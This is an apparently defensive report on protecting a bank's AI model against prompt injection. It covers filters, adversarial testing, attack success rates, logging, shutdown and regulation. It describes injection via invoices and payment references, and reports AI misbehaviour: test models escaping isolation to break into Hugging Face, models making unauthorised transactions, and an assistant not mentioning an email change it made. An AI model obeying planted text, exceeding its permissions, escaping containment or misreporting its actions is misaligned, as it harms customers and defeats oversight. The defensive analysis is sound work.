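Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If each of the six checks for the plumber's invoice has a 1% false alarm rate and the errors are independent, about 6% of such requests would set off at least one false alarm.

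### Deciding what an alert should do

Hermon and colleagues give a rule for when to block a flagged message. Let *p* be the probability that the message is an attack, *L* the loss if an attack gets through and *F* the loss from blocking an honest customer. Blocking is better when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *L*).

Suppose an attack costs the bank £500 on average and blocking an honest customer costs £10 in staff time and lost goodwill. Blocking is then worthwhile if *p*, the probability that an alert is real, is above 10/510, or about 2%. In the example, only 0.94% of alerts are real, so blocking every flagged message would cost an average of £9.91 per alert, compared with £4.71 for letting them all through. With PromptShield's detector, 6.1% of alerts are real, so blocking is worthwhile. The bank has to estimate *p* from alerts that staff have reviewed, because a filter score of 0.95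 doesn't mean a 95% chance of attack.

The bank's third choice is to reduce the assistant's permissions for the rest of the conversation. The assistant could still explain fees and show balances but would send the customer to the ordinary payment screen. If this causes each honest customer £1 of inconvenience and prevents the loss, it costs 99p per alert on average, less than either alternative. Ordinary code has to enforce the reduction, by removing the payment tool or issuing a read-only token.

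Asking the customer to rephrase or confirm a request is gentler than blocking it, and it helps an honest customer whose wording set off the filter. But an attacker can confirm or try again. Asking also makes little sense when the suspicious words came from an invoice, since the customer didn't write them and may not be able to see them.

If a filter flags a payment reference as suspicious, the application should withhold only that reference and tell the customer it has done so. If it blocked the whole request, a sender could use a payment reference to lock the customer out of the assistant.

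The bank can combine these responses by blocking the most likely attacks, reducing permissions for less certain cases and logging the rest. Cloudflare advises its customers to start by logging everything scoring below about 40, then review the flagged prompts and lower the threshold if any are legitimate. It also suggests combining the injection score with signs that a request is automated, which should help with mass attacks. Another suggested rule blocks possible injections that also contain personal data, but it suits a bank poorly because a customer disputing a card payment may well type their own card number.

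### The dispute over filters

Supporters argue that filters stop common attacks cheaply. Jacob and colleagues point out that a bank can add a detector without retraining its model, while most other model defences require expensive training. A central filter can also cover assistants built by different teams. An architect at the web company Newfold Digital told Cloudflare that most of Newfold's teams were adding their own safeguards but that gaps were inevitable. In the Palit and Woods test, Lakera Guard caught half the attacks, taking well under a tenth of a second for each. Using such a filter is worthwhile if the attacks it misses can do little harm.

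Some evidence also supports using several imperfect defences together. When Deep and colleagues removed the exact output check from their combined defence, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none extracted a complete secret. The input filter and each of the prompt-based defences eventually leaked secrets when used alone. IBM likewise recommends layering defences because no single measure is foolproof.

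Critics reply that a probabilistic filter is not a security boundary, because a boundary has to hold every time. If a filter catches 95% of attacks and an attacker makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better. Deep and colleagues conclude that ordinary application code must enforce security boundaries, and David C makes a similar argument about relying on the model.

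Cloudflare's *New AI-native attack vectors emerging with generative AI* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that "probabilistic security is required" because the output of AI models can vary unpredictably. That is a good argument for a filter on free text, where no exact rule can separate every harmful sentence from every harmless one. It doesn't apply to account access, where the ownership check gives an exact answer.

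The supporters' evidence justifies using filters to reduce the number of attacks, flag conversations for staff to review and decide when to withdraw a tool. Filters are also among the few defences against harms that permissions don't prevent, such as abusive replies or hidden text that distorts a summary of a loan agreement. The critics are right that a filter should never decide who may read an account or be used to justify giving the assistant broader access.

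A bank can check whether it is using a filter suitably by asking what would happen if the filter failed for a day. If customers would see more strange answers and staff would lose some alerts, the filter's role is suitable. If one customer could read another's transactions, the bank needs to fix the accounts API before spending more time tuning the filter's thresholds.

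## Testing against attackers who adapt

The bank can switch off a filter in a test copy of the assistant, then attack the copy to see how much harm an attacker could do if that filter failed. It can test its other controls the same way. Published scores for a model can't replace these tests because they don't cover the bank's own tools, permissions and internal services.

### A test programme for the example bank

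The team builds the copy from the real gateway, assistant application, prompts, tools and internal services. It fills the copy with invented customers and connects the payments API to a simulated payment network. Each invented customer has a few unique details, such as a made-up merchant name, so ordinary code can search other customers' chats for them.

#### What counts as a failure

The team should define a failure as an outcome, such as an internal service accepting a call it should have refused. The model's output is poor evidence of what happened. On Pedro and colleagues' test job site, the assistant changed a user's email address, and its reply didn't mention the change. A model's output can also report a payment that never happened.

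*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if money moves without authorisation or credentials leak, and checks both in the logs. It does not count statements of intent. It also records the size of each loss, because a pass-or-fail score would not distinguish a ¥50 loss from a ¥40,000 one.

| What the tester does | What counts as a failure | Where the team looks |
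|---|---|---|
| Logs in as one customer and asks for another's transactions | The accounts API returns any of the other customer's records | Accounts API log |
| Plants an instruction in an invoice or payment reference | The payments API accepts a draft the customer didn't ask for | Payments log |
| Changes only the account number printed on an invoice | The approval screen gives no warning about where the number came from | Stored draft and screen |
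| Plants false text in a policy document | The assistant gives the wrong fee | Answer, compared with the real fee schedule |
| Calls the accounts API directly, using one customer's token | The API returns another customer's records | Accounts API log |
| Alters a draft after the customer approves it | The payments API sends the money | Payments log |

A test that uses only the chat box would miss the indirect routes. To cover them, one script plants the text and another simulates an honest customer who later asks an ordinary question. The second script should vary its questions, since an instruction in a payment reference might work when the customer asks for a summary of their spending but not when they ask for their balance.

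The team also needs to record which control stopped each attack. Suppose the model follows a planted instruction in 40 of 300 tests, and the accounts API's ownership check blocks all 40 calls. No records leak, but only because of that check. Repeating the tests with each control switched off in turn would reveal other places where the bank relies on a single control.

Tests should also include ordinary tasks, some with hostile text present. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an agent protected by PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags. Under one attack, the filter blocked most injections, but the agent finished only 16.19% of the tasks its users had asked for. Measuring the false alarm rate on everyday messages requires a separate test on real traffic.

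#### Repeating the tests

The bank should run the programme again whenever it changes the model, a prompt, a tool or a permission. FINOS warns that an unannounced change by the model's vendor can also undermine earlier test results. Some vendors let customers pin a version, meaning they stay on it until they choose to switch. If the vendor doesn't offer this, the bank can run a short set of tests daily to detect changes.

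Even a pinned model can respond differently to the same input, so each test needs more than one run. If an attack works one time in ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time. Twenty independent runs have an 88% chance of detecting it at least once.

### Why a fixed list of attacks overstates safety

Testing with a list of known attack strings is useful for checking that a fixed vulnerability hasn't returned. But it overstates how safe the system is, because developers may have tuned the model or its filters against those strings, and a real attacker whose first message fails will try another.

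Old tests also become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two earlier injection tests because recent models scored too close to perfect for the results to be informative. GPT-6 Astra still failed to resist some attacks in a newer test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

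A large set of attacks can still lack variety. Help Net Security reports an experiment in which one automated tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. Researchers retrained the model on each set, then tested both versions against three unfamiliar attacks. At its worst, the version trained on the larger set failed in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other.

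The researchers think this is partly because the tools kept rewording the same few tricks. The test was small, and they had chosen tasks where simple attacks already worked, but the larger collection also did worse in three of the four setups. A bank should therefore ask a testing company how many different techniques and routes it covered, as well as how many attacks it ran.

Defences that hold against known attacks can fail against attacks designed to beat them. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (first published in October 2025 and presented at USENIX Security 2026), found that most of the 12 published defences it tested failed in over 90% of adaptive attacks.

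#### Lessons from LLMail-Inject

Microsoft tested defences against adaptive attackers in a public contest that ran from December 2024 to February 2025. *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, from the company's security response centre, describes the design. Entrants sent emails to a simulated user whose assistant could read mail and take actions. They won a level by getting the assistant to take a specific action the user hadn't requested.

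Each level combined a scenario, one of two models, and a defence. The defences included classifiers, a second model as judge, markers on untrusted text, and all of these together. Entrants knew which defence they faced and could keep revising their emails. The 224 teams made 370,724 submissions, an average of about 1,650 each.

The top entrant, competing alone, solved 36 levels, but most submissions failed. Damianakis and Psounis report that about 2% of distinct submissions to this contest and another succeeded. A defence can therefore stop nearly every attempt and still be broken by a patient attacker. They also found that entrants favoured kinds of attack that widely used benchmarks underrepresent, so a good score on those benchmarks is less reassuring.

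Entrants couldn't see the assistant's replies, but the winner pointed out that real attackers could, by practising on their own accounts. At the example bank, a fraudster could open an account, upload invoices to it and see how the assistant responds. The bank's testers should therefore see the assistant's replies, know how the defences work and have time to revise their attacks.

Both models in the contest are now old, so the contest's success rates don't apply to a current assistant. Microsoft's follow-up contest added a blocklist of the attacks that had worked, including paraphrases, and improved other defences. A bank can likewise add every successful attack to its regression tests, but it should keep asking testers for new attacks.

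Old attacks can still work after a bank changes vendors. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on a 2025 contest, Zou reports that 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models. An attacker can therefore develop attacks on one model before trying them on the bank's.

### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each attack attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the chances of the others. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

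| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 63% |

A model that stops 95% of attempts will probably fail at least once against an attacker who makes 50. Reducing the share of attempts that succeed from 5% to 0.2% helps a lot against that attacker, but much less against one who makes 500.

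#### What a test with no failures can show

The bank can use the same formula to work out what a clean test rules out. If the true failure rate were 1%, the bank would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of seeing no failures in 300 independent tests. At 95% confidence, a clean result therefore rules out rates above about 1%, but not a rate just below that. At that rate, an attacker with 50 attempts could still have nearly a 40% chance of success.

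If a series of independent tests produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of tests. To rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 such tests without a failure. For a severe harm, such as opening another customer's account, it is much easier to have the accounts API check that the customer owns the account than to show by testing that the model never makes the wrong call.

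#### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula can be too pessimistic because some tasks are easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. The average success rate is 5%, which the formula translates into success on 92% of tasks after 50 attempts on each. The attacker would actually succeed on only about half of them.

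Results for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, show a similar gap. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

The formula underestimates the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure, because later attempts have a better chance than earlier ones. Once a fraudster finds wording that works on the example assistant, the same wording may work for thousands of customers, since they all use the same model and prompt.

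The clean-test calculation has the same weakness. If the bank runs ten attacks 30 times each, it has 300 results but has tried only ten attacks, so the 1% limit is weak evidence of how often an eleventh would succeed.

### Agent tests set in banks

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, was an early test of agents with simulated bank accounts. Its banking section pairs nine attacker goals with 16 user tasks, the same tasks Garby and colleagues used to test CaMeL. AgentDojo records both whether the agent completes the user's task and whether the attacker succeeds, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything.

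Good results on AgentDojo's stock attacks are no longer very informative. Help Net Security reports that those attacks worked less than 0.5% of the time against agents trained with a new defence called PIPETTE. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. Adaptation accounts for only part of the gap, because the 40 tasks were known weak spots and the first figure is a percentage of attempts while the second is a percentage of tasks.

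*FraudBench* (2026) points out that AgentDojo and similar tests don't give the agent privileged access to a realistic customer database and a large collection of internal documents, so they can't show whether the example assistant would open a stranger's account. *FraudBench* adds both, along with long conversations, several kinds of fraud, and rules that make an action's safety depend on what happened earlier. For example, a request for a replacement card may be more suspicious just after a change of address.

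*FinVault* (2026) covers a wider range of financial work. Its scenarios include personal credit, mortgages, insurance and securities, according to *FinHarness* (2026), which used *FinVault* to test a defence. Compliance professionals and security researchers wrote the first *FinVault* attacks, a model produced variations, and people checked them. Besides ordinary injections, the attacks include false claims of authority and emotional appeals. Attacks on the most vulnerable model succeeded 50% of the time.

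*FinHarness* ran each case only once, with the model set to minimise random variation. That makes defences easier to compare, but a bank's live assistant may vary more. The example bank would learn more by adapting the scenarios to its own tools than by relying on the scores.

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* measures how many of an attacker's claims the agent checks with its tools, which is a useful measure for payments. The example bank could measure how often its assistant looks up the saved payee when an invoice gives a new account number for a familiar plumber.

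### How well current models resist injection

Vendors publish test results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and later those for Opus 4.8. The Opus 5 figures come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's system card. The Gemini and Nemotron results come from Gray Swan's tracker and appear in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

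| Model | Test | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | Off | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 1 | On | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan indirect injection | 1 | Not reported | 0.2% |
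| Claude Opus 5 | Same | 15 | Not reported | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan indirect injection, 1,810 attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | Not reported | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | Not reported | 94.3% |

The results in the table come from different tests, so they don't rank the models. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, has a 20.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card, but 27.0% after 15 attempts on another set of Gray Swan attacks in OpenAI's card. A bank can compare models within one card or within the tracker, but comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with Astra's 8.5% would be unreliable.

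Results for the same model also vary by task. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attackers usually succeeded within 200 attempts when it operated a computer through its screen. Neither setting closely resembles that of a bank assistant that reads invoices.

#### Attempts and scenarios

Two attack success rates from the same test can also differ greatly. For Opus 4.8, testers made ten attempts in each of 129 web environments. VentureBeat explains that Anthropic reported both the share of the 1,290 attempts that succeeded and the share of environments where at least one attempt succeeded.

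Suppose 26 of the 1,290 attempts, or 2%, had succeeded. If each success came in a different environment, the attackers would have broken into 20% of the environments, and the weakness would be widespread. If all 26 came in the same three environments, the figure would be 2.3%, and the developers would have three environments to investigate.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, a large improvement on earlier models. But if those scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at 95% confidence. The result is also for Anthropic's own software, so a bank that builds its own application may not have the same protections.

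#### Where the attacks come from

Gray Swan collects attacks through public contests. The company's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and broke every model. The attackers had to get an agent to do harm without the user noticing. That goal is realistic at a bank, because a customer who notices something odd may refuse to approve the payment.

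The attacks in Astra's test came from contests held months before its release, so people had probably not refined them against Astra. The 8.5% may therefore understate what a determined attacker could achieve. But Gray Swan selected the attacks, and most hostile text that reaches a bank is probably less skillfully written.

AI companies are closely involved in this work. The research paper on the contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from British and American government institutes. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, though Nvidia's Nemotron came last in the injection test.

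### What better resistance changes for a bank

The more attacks the model resists, the less often the bank has to rely on its other controls. Suppose fraudsters send customers 10,000 invoices, each with a hidden instruction telling the assistant to draft a second payment. The assistant would draft about 500 of these payments if the attack succeeded 5% of the time, but only about 20 at a success rate of 0.2%. Customers would then have fewer fraudulent drafts to catch, and staff fewer cases to investigate.

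A bank should therefore consider resistance to attack when it chooses a model. The gap between 2.3% and 94.3% on Gray Swan's tracker is particularly relevant to a bank that wants to keep customer data on its own servers by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. iAfrica reports that such models were generally more vulnerable, so a bank that chooses one may need narrower tools or more filtering to compensate.

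Resistance to injection doesn't help when there is no injected instruction, as with the joint-account request or an invoice on which the fraudster has changed only the account number. Models can also exceed their authority without an attacker. In OpenAI's tests on difficult workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 38.0%. Written instructions on when to ask for confirmation reduced these figures to 4.3% and 7.4%. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so ordinary use should produce fewer, but a bank still shouldn't rely on the model to ask before acting.

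These figures also go out of date quickly. By mid-November 2026, Gray Swan had already listed results for GPT-6.2 Astra. When the example bank moves to a newer model, it should repeat its own tests even if the vendor reports better resistance, because the new model may choose tools differently or follow instructions in an invoice that the old one ignored.

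## Monitoring, shutdown and evidence for supervisors

A bank has to watch its live assistant, be able to stop it quickly, and keep enough records to work out what went wrong, because testing before release won't reveal everything the assistant may do. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist who used to work for a US bank regulator, told Reuters that deployed agents can behave in ways that testing did not identify, according to the Hindustan Times. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) also warns, in guidance quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that an agent's actions can change over time, especially if it gets new tools or prompts.

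### Recording enough to reconstruct an incident

If a customer complains that the assistant helped her pay a fraudster, staff need records from every hop to find out why. Those records must share a conversation number, which the gateway assigns at hop 1.

| What to record | Hop | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The message, the login session and the time | 1 | Who made the request |
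| The uploaded file and the text extracted from it | 1 and 6 | Whether the model received words the customer couldn't see |
| Each retrieved document or record, its version and who wrote each field | 6 | Whose text could have influenced the model |
| The versions of the model, system prompt and tool descriptions | 3 | Whether a recent change caused the fault |
| The model's exact output | 4 | Which calls it requested and what it told the customer |
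| Each tool call, the customer and agent named in the token, and the records returned | 5 and 6 | Which data left which service, and on whose authority |
| The policy check's verdict and the version of the rule | Between 4 and 5 | Whether a control failed or never ran |
| The payment draft as displayed, and the approval | 7 and 8 | What the customer agreed to |

Staff can't replace a missing answer by running the model again, because it may respond differently to the same input.

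The identity in each tool call is particularly useful. With one service account for everyone, the accounts API's log would have shown the same name beside every request. A delegated token adds the customer's and the assistant's names to each log entry. The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), also suggests giving each agent its own identifier.

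The draft also suggests recording an agent's reasoning at each decision it makes alone. Some models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. FINOS objected that this text may not reflect how the model reached its decision, and asked the FSB to recommend recording decisions and actions instead. One of the draft's examples cites research with the same finding. The bank can keep the reasoning as a clue for investigators, but it should rely on the tool calls to establish what happened.

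### Keeping the records out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can remove evidence of a mistake or an attack. At the example bank, ordinary code writes the log, and the model has no tool that reads or changes it. The log service accepts new entries but has no command for altering old ones. Each entry contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, the hashes after it no longer match.

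Anyone who controlled the whole log service could recompute every hash, so the bank should copy the latest hash every few minutes to a separate system that another team runs.

The gateway, the application and the internal services should each send their own log entries. If the accounts API logs a request that has no matching tool call in the application's log, someone may be using a stolen token.

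The log also contains hostile text, including any instructions hidden in invoices. Staff might use a language model to summarise a long log, and the FSB's draft lists AI-assisted incident response as a tool firms could adopt. That model would read the hidden instructions too, so it should not be able to close alerts or delete entries.

### The privacy cost of keeping conversations

A complete log contains salaries, payments to clinics and details of people who aren't customers, such as a customer's plumber. It can be more revealing than the account records because customers often explain in the chat why they are making a payment. British and EU data protection law bars firms from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

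The bank can start by storing each piece of text only once. For the plumber's invoice, the application sends the model 25,000 tokens over five passes, but only 6,000 of those are distinct text. The log can store that text and record which pieces went into each pass, so staff can still reconstruct every input exactly.

A bank can also delete conversations sooner than the records of tool calls and approvals. Choosing when to delete them is difficult because staff may need an old conversation to trace how a false account number got into an assistant's memory. One reasonable compromise would be to keep conversations for 90 days, or until staff close the case if there has been a complaint or an alert, and to keep records of memory changes longer.

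Storing only a hash of each conversation would protect privacy better, but staff could then only check a copy that someone else supplied. If the bank keeps the text, employees should need a case number to open it, and the log service should record who opens it. The model's vendor may also hold copies, so the bank needs to agree on retention limits with the vendor in their contract.

### Signals worth an alert

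Many alerts don't require anyone to read a conversation. The FSB's draft recommends looking for patterns of tool use that suggest misuse, such as an agent querying databases its task doesn't need or opening customer records more broadly than necessary. For the example bank, useful signals include these:

| Signal | What it may mean | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The API refuses one session's requests for five different customers' accounts | Someone is trying account numbers | End the session and suspend the assistant for that login |
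| The accounts API receives a request with no matching tool call | Someone has stolen a token | Cancel the token |
| Several customers pay the same new account, using a number from uploaded documents | A fraudster is sending out invoices | Hold the payments and phone a customer |
| An agent signs in with an employee's credentials | The agent has obtained a password | Disable the credentials and disconnect the agent |
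| Tool calls per request double after a release | The new version has a fault | Return to the previous version |
| One service stops sending log entries | The logging has failed or someone has turned it off | Restrict the assistant until the entries resume |

The first alert counts refusals because some people have good reason to view many accounts, such as an accountant who may have authority over 50 clients' accounts. An honest customer will rarely mistype five account numbers in one session. By the time this alert fires, the ownership check has already protected the records, and staff have a chance to stop the person before they find a gap. If a session ever receives a record the customer has no right to see, the check has failed, and the bank should turn off the account tool automatically.

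Monitoring can also cover how people approve actions. The draft suggests investigating reviewers who approve everything an agent proposes and those who keep overriding it. The example bank could measure how many customers tap "approve" within two seconds of a strong warning.

### The Hugging Face incident and the banks' response

Agents can also exceed their limits when nobody is attacking them. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They exploited software flaws to enter outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it had tested them with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

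On 23 November 2026, Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized US banks had responded by tightening controls on their own agents. Banks had also set up internal teams to study how the models got past their restrictions, look for similar weaknesses in the banks' own systems and recommend further protections. One source said the incident had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models.

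The version of the report in the Hindustan Times attributes the measures to the following numbers of sources.

| Measure | Sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what internal agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems | Four |
| Reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent and identify any processes it created | Four |
| Restricting agents' credentials and keeping test systems apart from daily operations | Two |
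| Limiting how long agents can keep working | One |
| Limiting how much work they can do | One |
| Testing backup processes for loans, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews | One |

All of these sources are unnamed, and the article doesn't identify any bank that restricted its own agents. The single-source claims could all come from the same person. It is also unclear how much of this is new, because three sources said some of the access controls already existed and banks had since tested, reinforced or extended them. cash.ch, which carried a German version of the Reuters report, says many banks had such restrictions before July. The sources knew of no bank that had suffered a similar incident.

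The reported measures are still sensible, because limits on running time and workload reduce the damage an agent can do, whatever caused it to misbehave. According to one source, the lesson is that written instructions alone may not prevent unwanted actions. The failure of TicketOracle's hardened prompt is consistent with that lesson.

How urgently a bank needs these measures depends on what its agents can do. The example assistant has no tool for running code, so it has few ways to escape its limits. BNY's code-patching agent is more like the models in OpenAI's tests.

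One of Reuters's sources said banks now treat agents more like employees, with defined credentials and permissions. The FSB's June draft suggested treating agents as "synthetic employees", but its final guidance of 15 October removed the phrase, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Firms should instead recognise that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The comparison is useful for access controls, since an agent should have its own login and only the permissions its job requires. It becomes misleading if managers expect the agent to question a strange instruction as an experienced employee would.

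### An incident at the example bank

Suppose the example bank releases a new version of its application at 09:00 on a Tuesday. A programming mistake causes the application to label text from uploaded documents as text the customer typed, so the approval screen no longer warns customers about new account numbers from invoices. Nobody notices.

From 10:00, customers who have received doctored invoices approve 20 payments an hour, each of £300, to a fraudster's accounts. The payments API holds every payment to a new payee for 30 minutes before sending it. The bank responds as follows.

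1. Detect. At 10:40, an alert shows that six customers have paid the same new account. A fraud analyst phones one of them, who says she took the account number from an emailed invoice and didn't check it.
2. Revoke tokens. At 11:00, the engineer on duty stops the identity service from issuing tokens that let the assistant draft payments. Tokens issued just before then could still work for five minutes, so the engineer also sets the payments API to reject all new drafts from the assistant.
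3. Stop queued actions. Customers could still approve drafts that are already on their screens, and the API would still send approved payments as their 30 minutes ran out. The engineer cancels the unapproved drafts and freezes the queue. Ten fraudulent payments have already left the bank, and ten are still in the queue.
4. Switch to a manual process. The app sends customers to the ordinary payment screen, and staff check the frozen payments by hand. The assistant continues to answer questions about fees and balances.
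5. Find affected customers. Staff first search the log for payments to the known fraudulent accounts. They then search for every draft since 09:00 in which an account number from an upload has the wrong label. The second search includes many honest invoices, but it can also find victims who paid accounts that nobody has reported yet.
6. Notify. The bank contacts the receiving banks first, because they may still be able to freeze the money. It then tells the affected customers and any supervisor it has a duty to inform. If personal data had leaked, a British bank would have 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk.
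7. Restore. Engineers correct the label, add the fault to the regression tests and turn payment drafts back on for a small group of customers. They extend this to everyone once the alerts stay quiet. Staff keep the logs of the incident beyond their normal deletion date.

Staff need to practise these steps, particularly the manual process, which they may otherwise never have used under pressure. The FSB's draft recommends including AI failures in firms' regular exercises and sharing information about incidents and near misses. It cites a British industry group that has added AI to its library of scenarios for banks. In one scenario, an attacker uses AI agents to create staff accounts, then uses those accounts to steal data and money.

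#### How the time to shutdown changes the loss

In this incident, customers approve £6,000 of fraudulent payments an hour, or £100 a minute. Freezing the queue saves the payments approved in the last 30 minutes. If the receiving banks recover nothing, the losses are:

| Time from first fraudulent approval to shutdown | Approved | Stopped in the queue | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | £3,000 | £3,000 | £0 |
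| 1 hour | £6,000 | £3,000 | £3,000 |
| 2 hours | £12,000 | £3,000 | £9,000 |
| 6 hours | £36,000 | £3,000 | £33,000 |

Increasing the time from one hour to two triples the loss. If honest customers were using £60,000 of the bank's £100,000 cap on total payments to new payees, the cap would take more than six hours to stop the fraud.

The bank can save time by deciding in advance who may order a shutdown. In the example, the alert took 40 minutes to appear, and the phone call and decision took another 20. If the engineer had waited an extra hour for a director's permission, customers would have lost another £6,000.

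A mistaken shutdown also has a cost. Suppose customers normally approve 10,000 assistant-drafted payments a day, or about 417 an hour, and making each payment through the ordinary screen instead causes £1 of inconvenience. An hour without payment drafts then costs £417, while an hour of continued fraud costs £6,000. Shutting down is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the fraud is real exceeds about 7%.

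Turning off the whole assistant would inconvenience many more people without stopping any more fraud, so the bank needs several levels of shutdown. The FSB's draft likewise describes kill switches that range from stopping a system completely to handing its work back to people in stages.

Even a fast human response may be too slow to contain a leak of customer records. A script that exploited a flaw to read one customer's records every second would reach 600 customers in ten minutes, and the bank couldn't get the data back. If software turned off the tool after the fifth unauthorised read, the leak would affect five customers.

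### What supervisors require and recommend

Supervisors will want evidence, before any incident, that the bank can do all this. Some of what they ask for is law, such as the EU's rules on technology failures, but much of the material specific to AI is guidance. PCI DSS, which covers payment card data, is separate from both.

#### Binding rules under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms in the EU since 17 January 2025. It covers their technology in general, so it also covers a bank's AI assistant.

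A bank must record its technology incidents and classify them by factors such as the number of clients affected, data lost, duration and cost. It must report a major incident to its supervisor in three stages. The first notice is due within four hours of the bank classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of the bank becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one. The bank must also tell clients without undue delay if a major incident affects their financial interests.

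The invoice fraud, which involved 20 customers and a loss of £3,000, would probably not count as major, but a flaw that exposed thousands of customers' records might. If staff classified such a flaw as major at 14:00, the first notice would be due by 18:00 that day. They would be unlikely to know the cause by then, but with a searchable log they could at least estimate how many customers were affected.

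DORA also covers suppliers, including the vendor that hosts the model at hop 3. The bank remains responsible for its own compliance. It must keep a register of its technology contracts and get the supplier to agree to help with incidents involving the supplier's service. If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs audit rights and a plan for leaving the supplier. For the example assistant, the exit plan could be to switch to a second vendor's model that the bank has already tested, or to fall back on the ordinary app and extra call-centre staff.

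#### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, so they cover DBS and its corporate assistant. Breaching a MAS guideline is not an offence in itself, but MAS can consider it when assessing an institution's risk. The guidelines therefore have more force than a voluntary framework but less than DORA.

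Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists two phases. The sections on oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls throughout an AI system's life follow a year later.

Institutions will need an inventory of their AI systems that lists approved uses, training data and the people accountable, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. They will also need an internal process for reporting AI incidents. A bank remains accountable when a third-party chatbot leaks data or gives wrong information. If the bank can't reduce a supplier's risk to an acceptable level, the Monetary Authority of Singapore expects it to consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service.

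MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes two documents from March 2026 that offer banks practical advice in the meantime: a MAS toolkit with case studies and a handbook from Singapore's bank association on safeguards for generative AI.

#### Voluntary frameworks

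The FSB's final guidance contains 12 practices and is not legally binding. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the guidance links the amount of human oversight to a system's importance, risk, autonomy and complexity, and to how well people can explain its behavior. Firms should define the conditions under which an agent must ask for approval. At the example bank, one condition would be a new account number taken from an uploaded document.

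The guidance may still affect what banks have to do. Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption*, written about the June draft, says the guidance is likely to influence supervisors and fits with DORA on matters such as documentation and supplier risk. A bank could therefore use many of the same records for both.

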